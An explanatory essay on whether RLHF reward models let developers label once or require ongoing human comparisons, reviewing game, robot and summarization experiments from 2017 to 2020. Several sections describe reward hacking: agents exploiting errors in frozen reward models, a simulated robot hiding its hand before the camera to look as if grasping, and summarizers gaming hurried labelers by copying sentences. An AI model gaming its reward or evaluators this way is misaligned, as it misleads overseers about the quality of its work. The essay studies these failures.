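# Whether learned reward models removed the need for continual human labeling

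## What a reward model is, and what training it only once would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems in which human judgments define what counts as a good output. Developers tried it on game-playing programs and simulated robots, and later on language models, including those behind ChatGPT. It relies on a reward model, a network that learns from human judgments to score outputs in people's place. The reward model saves a great deal of human work, but it was less clear whether developers could collect the judgments once, train the reward model and rely on it from then on, or would have to keep collecting new judgments as the system under training changed.

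Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for everything the system does. The system is called a policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs. Each output receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. In a video game, the score can supply the reward. Nobody has a formula for the quality of a summary, and people cannot read fast enough to score every summary themselves. A training run that draws 500 summaries at each of 2,000 steps produces a million of them, and one person spending a minute on each would need about eight working years to read them all. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, notes that an agent can need weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari game, so feedback on every interaction is "usually not practical". *AI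 Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that putting humans directly in the loop slows training.

People judge a sample, a network learns to predict their judgments, and the network scores the rest. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual procedure for language models. Developers first fine-tune a model to imitate example answers. They then draw pairs of answers from it, have people mark the better answer in each pair, and train a reward model on these comparisons. Reinforcement learning begins after people have finished labeling, and the reward model supplies every score.

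### From comparisons to scores

People compare better than they score. According to Leike and colleagues, humans generally do poorly when they hand out numerical rewards directly, partly because the numbers they give depend on how the agent currently behaves. A comparison asks only which of two outputs is better. To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. For a prompt x and two outputs A and B,

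P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

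The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Training adjusts it to make this loss small, on average, over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen output 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. The larger loss produces a stronger correction. The formula assumes that every output has a single underlying quality and that people's choices reflect it with some noise, which Lambert calls a useful approximation. The loss is computed only on outputs that somebody compared, so the model's scores for any other output are extrapolations.

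### The penalty for moving away

Developers rarely let the policy chase the score freely. The quantity they maximize is usually

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where y is the output, π is the policy under training and π₀ is the model it started from. The fraction compares how likely the two are to produce y. If the new policy produces some answer 20 times as readily as the old one did, the logarithm is about 3, and with β set to 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point.

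Averaged over the policy's own outputs, that logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over y drawn from π, of [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)].

The KL divergence between the policy and the starting model is zero when the two behave identically, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. People call it a distance, though swapping the two models generally changes its value. In the direction used here, it most heavily penalizes a policy that favors outputs the starting model almost never produced. The human comparisons are least likely to include those outputs, so the penalty also helps keep the policy near the kinds of outputs the reward model was trained on. Ackermann and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing extreme overoptimization, in which further training raises the reward model's score while quality as people judge it stalls or falls.

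The penalty does not remove the problem. Lambert shows that the policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). If the reward model overrates one answer by a single point and β is 0.1, the error multiplies that answer's odds against the others by e^10, or about 22,000. If β is 1, the error multiplies the odds by only 2.7, but a point the answer deserves also has only that effect.

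A cruder way to use a reward model leaves the policy alone. In best-of-n sampling, developers draw n outputs for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers usually put its KL divergence from the original model at

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. So even heavy selection moves a short way by this measure. The formula can overstate the movement badly, however. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* constructs a toy case, in that 2024 paper, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. A model with only two equally likely outputs behaves this way, because once selection always returns the better one there is nowhere further to go.

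### When the outputs leave the labels behind

In an invented example, a developer collects comparisons of news summaries. The first policy writes summaries of 20 to 40 words, and within that range people prefer longer ones because they contain slightly more facts. The reward model fits the data by giving a tenth of a point per word. It predicts that a 40-word summary beats a 30-word one 73% of the time and a 20-word one 88% of the time, which matches people's choices.

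Then reinforcement learning starts, and because longer summaries score higher, the policy ends up writing 120-word summaries. The reward model gives such a summary 12 points and a 40-word one 4, which predicts that people would pick the longer one 99.97% of the time. But readers find it padded and pick the shorter one. The data doesn't contradict the rule that longer is better, because nobody compared any 120-word summaries.

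This gap between the outputs a reward model learned from and those it later has to score is called distribution shift. More labels on the original kind of output do not close it. A million more comparisons of 20-to-40-word summaries would only measure the slope of the rule more exactly. Ackermann and colleagues prove a general version. Unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's outputs yield the reward model that best matches people on those outputs. On the current policy's outputs, its error is at least as large as that of the reward model that fits people best there, and the two errors are typically equal only at the first training step. The result assumes that the network cannot reproduce human judgment exactly. A network that could, given enough data, would not have this extra error. Leike and colleagues make a similar optimistic case that infinite data and enough capacity would recover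 the correct reward, but they add that the data must come "from the right distribution". With one-time labeling, developers have to choose that distribution before they know what outputs the policy will produce.

The direct remedy is to have people compare outputs of the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues call this costly and time-consuming, and propose reweighting the old comparisons instead. Each pair counts in proportion to

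[π(chosen) · π(rejected)] / [π₀(chosen) · π₀(rejected)],

so pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce matter more. They retrain the reward model at intervals during the run, always on the same labels, and in their experiments on summarization and chat this gave better policies than the standard method did. Retraining a reward model and collecting new labels are therefore separate decisions. But reweighting needs something to reweight. In the summary example it would promote the 40-word pairs and find no 120-word pair at all. Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had already warned about such weights in general: their variance becomes very large, or even infinite, unless the old and new distributions lie close together.

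### What the early proposals promised

That paper also gave the labor problem its name, scalable oversight. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. What the owner really wants is a result that would please someone who spent a few hours inspecting it, but nobody has those hours for every training example. The authors proposed to combine a few calls to this expensive standard with frequent calls to a cheap proxy, which the system might learn. In one version, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, and it may be able to request the ones that would teach it most. A model trained to predict the reward fills in the others. The hope was for a good cleaning policy from "an extremely small number of detailed evaluations". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a 2021 guide, puts it as "only occasionally needing feedback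 from a human expert". (The term has since acquired another sense. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets beside it a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors.)

Leike and colleagues built a research agenda on learned reward models, in which the reward model and the agent learn at the same time: "we are training the agent with the user in the loop". In early experiments with frozen reward models, agents had found loopholes that nobody could close without further feedback. Feedback during training would let the reward model learn about the situations the agent actually reaches. Constant feedback would take too much of the user's time, so they wanted the agent to help decide when to ask, for instance when the reward model is uncertain. They also wanted reward models that stay accurate in situations the agent has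 never visited, which one-time labeling requires, but wrote that it was unclear what a principled solution would be.

Under their agenda, humans would do a shrinking share of the work. In recursive reward modeling, agents that have already learned simpler tasks help the user evaluate the next agent, and the user leaves more of the detail to these helpers at each level. The user still gives feedback to train every new agent.

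Neither proposal claims that people could label once and never again. The closest idea is "reward pretraining" in Amodei and colleagues, where developers train a fixed reward function in advance, isolated from the agent. They offered it as a possible defense against agents that tamper with their own reward, not as a way to save labor, and noted the drawback that it "forfeits the ability to further learn the reward function". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes a reward function that adjusts to distribution shift as the agent learns, while the human "does not need to be present continuously". The claim that labeling is needed only once looks more like an inference, easily drawn from the size of the savings and from a recipe in which labeling ends before reinforcement learning starts.

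### Four questions, and a confusing pair of words

"Did reward models remove the need for human labeling?" runs together several questions that can have different answers for the same system.

1. How many human labels does each training step need? Here the reward model's contribution is plain, and experiments on games and simulated robots showed large savings as early as 2017.
2. Do people have to judge new outputs as the policy changes? This is the problem of the 120-word summaries, and the main matter in dispute.
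3. Do new tasks need new labels? Comparisons of news summaries may teach a reward model little about summaries of contracts, even if the policy has hardly moved.
4. Do people have to check the result? A rising score cannot reveal overoptimization, since the score is the thing that has gone wrong. A developer might need no new labels for training and still need some to find out whether training worked.

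Papers use "online" and "offline" in conflicting senses. For example, a run might keep sampling from the newest policy but score every sample with a reward model that never changes. This run is online by the definition in *BPO*, a 2024 paper on alignment methods, because it trains on samples from intermediate versions of the model. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) also calls it online, but reports that other researchers call it offline because a static reward model cannot represent the environment. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reserves "online" for systems that gather human preferences on new outputs in real time, which would exclude this run. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) would also exclude it, because it defines an online algorithm as one that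 can ask for further preference labels during training.

The term "on-policy" is also used loosely. Strictly, on-policy samples are outputs drawn from the current version of the policy, regardless of who or what judges them. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data often stretch the term to cover outputs from the current family of models. Under either definition, fresh samples are different from fresh human judgments. When a reward model labels new samples, it creates no new human preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) makes this point with the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source.

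It is safer to describe labeling by when people compare outputs. In one-time labeling, they finish before optimization starts, as in the recipe Ackermann and colleagues describe. In batched labeling, they compare outputs of the latest policy in rounds, and developers retrain the reward model and then the policy after each round. In continuous labeling, which Leike and colleagues had in mind, people keep comparing outputs while the policy trains, and the reward model changes during the run.

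## Game agents and simulated robots, 2017 to 2022

The experiments that made reward models practical for modern reinforcement learning used continuous labeling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the true score. People compared clips of the agents' behavior throughout training. The team also tried stopping the labeling before training ended, an early direct test of one-time labeling.

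### How the 2017 method worked

Three processes run at the same time, without waiting for one another. The agent plays and learns from the rewards that the reward model predicts. The software sends a person pairs of 1- to 2-second clips of the agent's play, and the person picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that the two can't be compared. The reward model trains on these judgments. The reward therefore keeps changing as the agent learns, so the team chose learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward.

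A clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula is the sum of the rewards predicted for its individual moments. The team also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

The reward model was usually an ensemble of three networks. Each network learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, and the agent received the average of their predictions as its reward. To choose which pairs people would compare, the software drew ten times as many as it needed and sent the ones on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests this is because a comparison can improve the reward model overall but concern behavior that has little to do with what the agent is currently learning.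 Choosing pairs that matched the agent's current policy made each label more useful.

Labeling slowed down during training but did not stop. On Atari, people first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained agent. After T million frames, new labels arrived at a rate roughly proportional to

5 / (T + 5),

so the rate fell to half after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. This gave the agent a reasonable reward model early on and left some labels for the new situations it reached later. The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, because new ones would otherwise have counted for little in a growing pile. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels it had dropped the oldest 2,500, including every comparison of untrained play.

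### What it saved

With 700 comparisons, agents on the robot tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated labels they performed slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward was also positive for behavior that usually leads to success. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert.

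The team also taught behaviors for which no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the comparisons took under an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, which produced a less elegant flip.

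An Atari run lasted 50 million steps. Each comparison covered two 25-step clips, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labor cost about $36 (five hours at the US minimum wage) and the computing about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. Labeling was also cheap enough that there was little reason to stop early.

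### When the labels came only at the start

The team removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In one variant, they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and these agents did poorly because of distribution shift. A reward model trained on the agent's early behavior captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximized this part could behave very strangely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and hardly ever scores, so the early clips probably showed many points lost and few won.

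In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) attribute the rallies to overestimated rewards in situations that nobody had judged. The paper itself concluded that, in general, human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than ...".

A program supplied the labels in this test and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so careless labelers cannot explain the failure. But the test put one-time labeling at a disadvantage because the early labels described an agent that began by acting at random, whereas a language model already writes fluent text before anyone compares its outputs. No KL penalty held the agent near its starting behavior either, which would have been pointless when that behavior was random play. The result is therefore weak evidence about how far a policy can move from a competent start before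 its reward model fails. OpenAI researchers later ran the same kind of test on text.

Timing may also have mattered in the runs with real people. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" lists mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and the contractors' uneven pace as possible causes. The uneven pace could concentrate labels in narrow parts of a game.

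Labeling throughout training corrects only the errors people notice. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, and evaluators approved because it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

### Freezing a finished reward model

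A reward model that fails when its labels come only from the start of a training run might still be reliable after learning from labels collected throughout the run. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their agents first imitated an expert player, then learned from comparisons as well. In each of 500 cycles, the agent played 100,000 steps with the reward model held fixed, the labeler compared new clips, and the reward model trained on those comparisons. The full schedule required 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours at the paper's assumed rate of 750 an hour. A program did most of the labeling, again using the true score.

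For each game, the researchers took the reward model from the most successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent had a complete reward model from the first step, but it did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. The paper reports no comparable collapse in Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert or Seaquest.

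The three games that failed were ones the authors had picked because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are rare, so many pairs of clips contain no points and end in a tie. Comparisons also don't record the size of the difference, so preferring a 100-point clip to a 10-point clip produces the same label as preferring an 11-point clip to it. The reward models tracked the true score fairly well over long stretches of play but less exactly over short ones, which an agent could exploit in games where the precise timing of a reward matters.

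The same weaknesses were present while labeling continued, but they did less damage. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but the drop was temporary. Once an agent uses a loophole often, clips of it appear in the comparisons, and the labeler can mark them down. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. So a reward model that was good enough for one agent while it was being corrected could fail badly for the next agent, which found different mistakes in it.

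The human labelers also caused problems. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized dying, which does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. More labels under the same instructions might have reinforced these habits.

### Why reuse sometimes fails

The 2018 paper covered the frozen test in about half a page. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied it in more detail in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using simulated labels and much simpler tasks. In one experiment, a simulated two-legged robot called the Half-Cheetah learned to run. The researchers kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how much the robot trained between them, so that total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. With more training, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained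 on its frozen reward model ran worse.

Their explanation is that a well-trained agent produces clips of mostly good running. The reward model then learns a lot about the difference between good and slightly better running, but little about the clumsy movements between falling over and running, where a new agent has to start. This conflicts somewhat with the advice to choose comparisons that match the current policy, because those labels help the agent being trained but may leave gaps in what the reward model needs to train a later one.

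Errors in a learned reward model can also be reduced without more labels. In a second experiment, an agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so few labels covered the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes mistakenly predicted high rewards there. Some new agents trained on such a network did better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged the predictions of five networks instead, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging lowered the mistaken predictions without further comparisons. McKinney and colleagues caution that what works in such small settings may not work in larger ones.

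A developer who needs only one working agent can keep it and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that a method whose reward model works only for the agent trained alongside it has not really learned a reward function. The problem is more practical for a developer who trains a new policy every few months, because the human comparisons collected for earlier policies may not be enough to train the new one.

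Other results on reusing reward models are mixed. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), new agents trained on a frozen reward model usually did slightly worse on a two-legged walking task than agents that had learned alongside the reward model. On a four-legged task, the new agents did better at some amounts of feedback when the reward model was learned with the paper's own method. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze reward models fitted to data from a pretraining phase. These were sufficient if they already captured the true reward, but otherwise, as in a test environment called Absent Supervisor, the agent exploited their errors and its performance collapsed. Researchers using a simulator can check the true score to see whether a reward model is good enough, but for a task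 with no score they would have to ask people.

Researchers still differ in whether they collect comparisons in advance. *PAWS* (2026) uses a fixed set and changes how the policy learns so that distribution shift does less harm. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) draws new pairs throughout training, though a language model judges them.

### Two rounds of tower building

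DeepMind tried batched labeling with real people. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained agents to follow instructions and answer questions in a simulated house. The agents first learned to imitate people. Then people gave them tasks, and raters watched the recordings and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. Two free-form episodes are usually too different to compare, so the reward model compared moments within one episode. If a rater had marked progress between two moments, the later one counted as better. The raters made 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes.

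The main experiment succeeded with a single collection of this feedback. During reinforcement learning, the agents responded to recorded instructions with nobody present. When people later tested the finished agent live, they judged 89% of its interactions successful. That was 93% of the rate humans achieved in the same role and clearly better than imitation alone. It probably helped that the agent was already competent when reinforcement learning began. The agent also continued to imitate people throughout reinforcement learning, which would have kept its behavior close to what the raters had seen.

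Even so, Abramson and colleagues call such reward models "local", useful only near the current policy, and write that people must provide more annotation as training proceeds. They tried this on one task. People asked the imitation agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, raters marked them, and the team trained a reward model and then a new agent. People then gave tower-building tasks to the new agent in another 66,000 episodes. The team updated the reward model using both sets and trained a second agent with it. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the success rates:

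| Builder | Towers built successfully |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 28% |
| After the first round of feedback | 57% |
| After the second round | 72% |
| Humans | 61% |

The second round added 15 percentage points, about half as much as the first, and took the agent past the human rate. Both agents started from the imitation agent, so the second did not start with any of the first one's training. But its reward model had learned from 121,000 episodes, compared with 55,000 for the first agent's. The team did not train a comparison agent on 66,000 extra episodes of the old agent's behavior, so some of the gain may have come from having more data.

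The tower task also took far more human labor than the backflip. If its episodes lasted the project's usual five minutes, people spent about 5,500 hours giving instructions in the second round alone, not counting the time raters spent watching recordings.

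## Summarization at OpenAI, 2019 and 2020

In 2019 OpenAI repeated the test of one-time labeling on text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two were style tasks, in which the model continued a passage of fiction and people picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive continuation. In the other two, the model summarized Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset, for "too long; didn't read") or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The team trained some policies with one-time labeling, which they called offline, and others with continuous labeling, which they called online.

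### How the labels arrived

Workers hired through the labeling company Scale AI saw four outputs for the same input and chose the best. The reward model learned from these choices through a formula that extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

P(the labeler picks output i) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

If all four scores are equal, each output has a 25% chance. An output that scores 1 point above three equal rivals has a 48% chance.

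With one-time labeling, all four outputs came from the original language model. With continuous labeling, the number of labels due after the policy had produced n of its N = 2 million training outputs was

L₀ + (L − L₀) · (1 − (1 − n/N)²),

where L₀ is the number collected before reinforcement learning began and L is the final total. A tenth of the way through the run, 19% of the remaining labels were due, and halfway through, 75%. If the labelers fell behind, training paused until they caught up.

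The team trained the reward model once before reinforcement learning and retrained it 19 times during it, each time after collecting the same number of new labels. Because labels arrived fastest at the start, about half of the retrainings happened in the first 30% of the run. Each retraining started from the original language model and made a single pass over every label collected so far, whereas the Atari researchers had discarded their oldest labels. The team also used some of the labels to measure progress. People chose among two outputs of the original model and two of the current policy, which showed how often the current policy won, and the team then added these choices to the training data.

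The reward model did most of the judging. The style tasks needed about one human choice for every 400 outputs the policy produced in training, and the main summarization runs needed about one for every 33.

### One collection was enough for style

After training, three labelers compared the policies' outputs on each of 1,024 inputs per task, and the majority decided which was better. Both policies in each row had the same number of labels.

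| Task | Labels for each policy | Won by one-time labeling | Won by continuous labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 48% | 52% |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 60,000 | 36% | 64% |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 60,000 | 35% | 65% |

On the style tasks, policies trained on labels collected once did as well as those trained with continuous labeling, and labelers preferred the one-time policies to the original GPT-2 in 88% and 86% of cases. Quadrupling the one-time labels to 20,000 made hardly any difference. Human judgments clearly mattered, since in the happiness task the policy trained on 5,000 human choices beat one trained on an automatic classifier of product reviews, 77% to 23%.

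The summarization result is less certain than its size suggests. Labelers did prefer the continuous policies, since with 1,024 inputs the choice of inputs could shift the result by only about 3 percentage points either way. But two training runs with identical settings can produce policies of different quality, and Ziegler and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs with people. In the same set of comparisons, the continuous policy with 60,000 labels lost 40% to 60% on TL;DR to one with 30,000. Twice as many labels should not make a policy worse, so luck in training can apparently produce a gap of that size, and continuous labeling's 64% to 36% win is not much larger. The better argument for a real effect is that continuous labeling won by nearly the same margin on both datasets.

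The introduction also gives the TL;DR result as 71% instead of 64%, without explanation. The 64% is probably more reliable because it comes from the full table of human evaluations. By ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one, the continuous policy led 28.7 to 25.6 on news but only 11.2 to 11.1 on TL;DR. Ziegler and colleagues caution that even the 3-point gap on news may be largely noise. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), says one-time labeling for summarization "performed poorly", which is rather strong, since the one-time policies still had higher ROUGE scores than the original model on both datasets.

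### Why summaries might need fresh labels

The style policies moved a considerable way from the original model, and labels on the original model's outputs still worked. The researchers adjusted the KL penalty during training to hold the descriptive policy at about 6 nats from the original model and the happy one at about 10. By the usual formula for best-of-n sampling, these distances correspond to picking the best of about 1,100 outputs and of about 60,000. For summarization, the team fixed the strength of the penalty instead of the distance, so we can't directly compare how far the two kinds of policy moved.

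A reward model can stay accurate as the policy moves far from the original model if the rule it has learned still holds for the new text. Smiling characters and friendly greetings make a passage happier whether the original GPT-2 or the trained policy wrote it. GPT-2 probably also had a usable representation of sentiment before it saw any of these labels. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned to classify sentiment from very few examples. Because people judged only style, the reward model did not have to recognize every kind of flaw. The KL penalty kept the text coherent and relevant, and without it the policies wrote incoherent text.

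OpenAI's researchers checked 30 of the original model's summaries from each dataset and found that only 6 from each were accurate. With one-time labeling, people therefore mostly chose among summaries with errors, and the reward model was trained on few good ones. The resulting policy often wrote inaccurate summaries.

After continuous labeling, the policy also copied a much larger share of its sentences word for word from the source. The share rose from about 4% in the original model to 71% for Reddit summaries, and from 8% to 98% for news summaries. The original outputs would have included few summaries made entirely of copied sentences, so a reward model trained only on them would have learned little about which sentences were worth copying. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not isolate it as the cause. The team also did not test whether a much larger one-time collection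 would have closed the gap, although ROUGE scores generally rose with more labels up to 60,000.

### The labelers liked copying

Labelers preferred the continuous policy's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on news. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a warning, because they themselves thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. Labelers preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the text, to the trained policy by 55% to 45% on TL;DR and 60% to 40% on news.

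Copying helped keep summaries accurate, since a sentence lifted whole from an article usually remains true. The labeling instructions penalized inaccuracy and did not mention copying. The continuous policy's summaries were accurate in 26 of 30 cases on TL;DR and 29 of 30 on news. Policies trained to imitate human summaries before the same reinforcement learning copied far less, but they swapped names and merged sentences incorrectly. Their summaries were accurate in 11 of 30 cases on TL;DR and 20 of 30 on news.

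This does not explain why people would reject accurate human-written summaries. OpenAI suggests that labelers wanted to work quickly and followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". Checking for copied text takes much less time than checking whether a paraphrase is accurate.

The policy copied at least somewhat selectively. It began 28.3% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% when the post opened with "hi", "so" or another filler word. The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so this selectivity cannot be attributed to the reward model.

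Continuous labeling did not correct the policy's tendency to copy sentences, and probably strengthened it. GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence, and labelers chose that summary. The policy then copied more often, which gave labelers more copied summaries to choose in the next comparisons. In Atari, new labels had closed loopholes because the labeler could see that the agent was playing badly. Here the labelers approved of the copying, so more rounds under the same instructions would not have helped.

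The same pool of labelers also judged the finished policies, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous" because the policy has learned to please those same people. This also complicates the comparison of labeling schedules. A policy with continuous labels had more chances to discover what the labelers liked, so part of its 64% may reflect better copying rather than better summaries. But Ziegler and colleagues also found that the one-time policy was often inaccurate, which suggests that this does not explain the whole difference.

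### What it cost to keep people in the loop

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that their best summaries required continuous labeling, but they did not want to use it again. The software had to gather labels, train the reward model and train the policy in one connected system, so a bug in any part could stop everything. Debugging was slow because the researchers could not easily change one component while keeping the others fixed. They often switched to one-time labeling to find a fault, then switched back.

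The most damaging problem was poor quality control. OpenAI typically needed each judgment within about 30 minutes of generating the outputs. Scale AI tested its freelancers with hidden questions whose answers trusted workers had already agreed on, but by the time it identified a careless worker, OpenAI might already have trained the reward model on that person's choices. The hidden questions used outputs of the original language model, so at first they looked just like the real questions. As the policy changed, the real questions no longer resembled them, and an attentive worker could in principle have told the two apart.

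The labels were noisy. When choosing among four outputs, two of the authors agreed with each other a little over 60% of the time. An author and a hired labeler agreed 44% of the time on sentiment and 38% on TL;DR, where random choice would give 25%. These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46%, which the appendix lists as the agreement between pairs of hired labelers. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but these drifted during training because labelers adjusted their scale to the policy's current outputs.

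The team had expected continuous labeling to be crucial, so they collected even the one-time labels under the same time pressure. This made the comparison fairer in one way, since neither method had better labelers. But one-time labeling normally lets developers take weeks to train workers and check their answers, which the team did not do. The experiment therefore compared labels of similar quality, and could not show whether carefully checked one-time labels would have worked better than hurried continuous ones.

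Having people label during training also did not guarantee that anyone would intervene when a run went wrong. In one run, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy still wrote natural text, but it learned to produce what the labelers rated worst. The labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They later suggested that any labeler should be able to halt a run, just as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production.

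For their next project, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in batches and retraining the reward model after each batch on all the labels so far. Each batch could take much longer than 30 minutes, and developers could examine the labels before using them. The authors cite earlier dialogue experiments in which batched and continuous training performed about equally well in simulation.

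### Four reward models, and more attention to labelers

OpenAI put most of this into practice the following year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the Reddit posts again, with models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labelers and retraining on all the data collected so far. They called this the offline setting, although the 2019 paper had used that term for one-time labeling.

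The team numbered its successive reward models rm1 to rm4. The first learned from about 10,800 comparisons and the last from about 64,700. No policy had yet been trained against a reward model when people labeled the first set, so they compared only human-written summaries and the outputs of models trained to imitate them. Later batches added summaries from policies optimized against earlier reward models, through best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. At most 53,900 of the 64,700 comparisons, or 83%, could have involved an optimized policy. The true number is lower, because the later batches also contained many summaries from unoptimized models and from people.

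Stiennon and colleagues chose which policies to sample for each round as they went, and thought a simpler, more systematic approach could probably reproduce their results. They did not train a comparison policy on 64,700 labels from the first models alone, so the paper shows that batched labeling works but not that the later rounds were necessary.

In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, a 2020 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Rohin Shah wrote that the team ran a fairly small number of rounds, mainly because large batches are more practical and researchers can analyze each one as a unit. But a commenter called nostalgebraist wrote there that reward learning happened "roughly once". Nostalgebraist's description fits any single policy, which trained against one unchanging reward model. It fits the whole project less well, since the final reward model was trained on about six times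 as many labels as the first.

OpenAI worked much more closely with its labelers in 2020 than it had in 2019. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the OpenAI post that accompanied the paper, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour regardless of how many summaries they judged, which removed the incentive to judge quickly by looking for copied sentences. The researchers trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held video calls with them. Labelers and researchers agreed on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because each comparison had two options rather than four, so chance agreement would be 50%.

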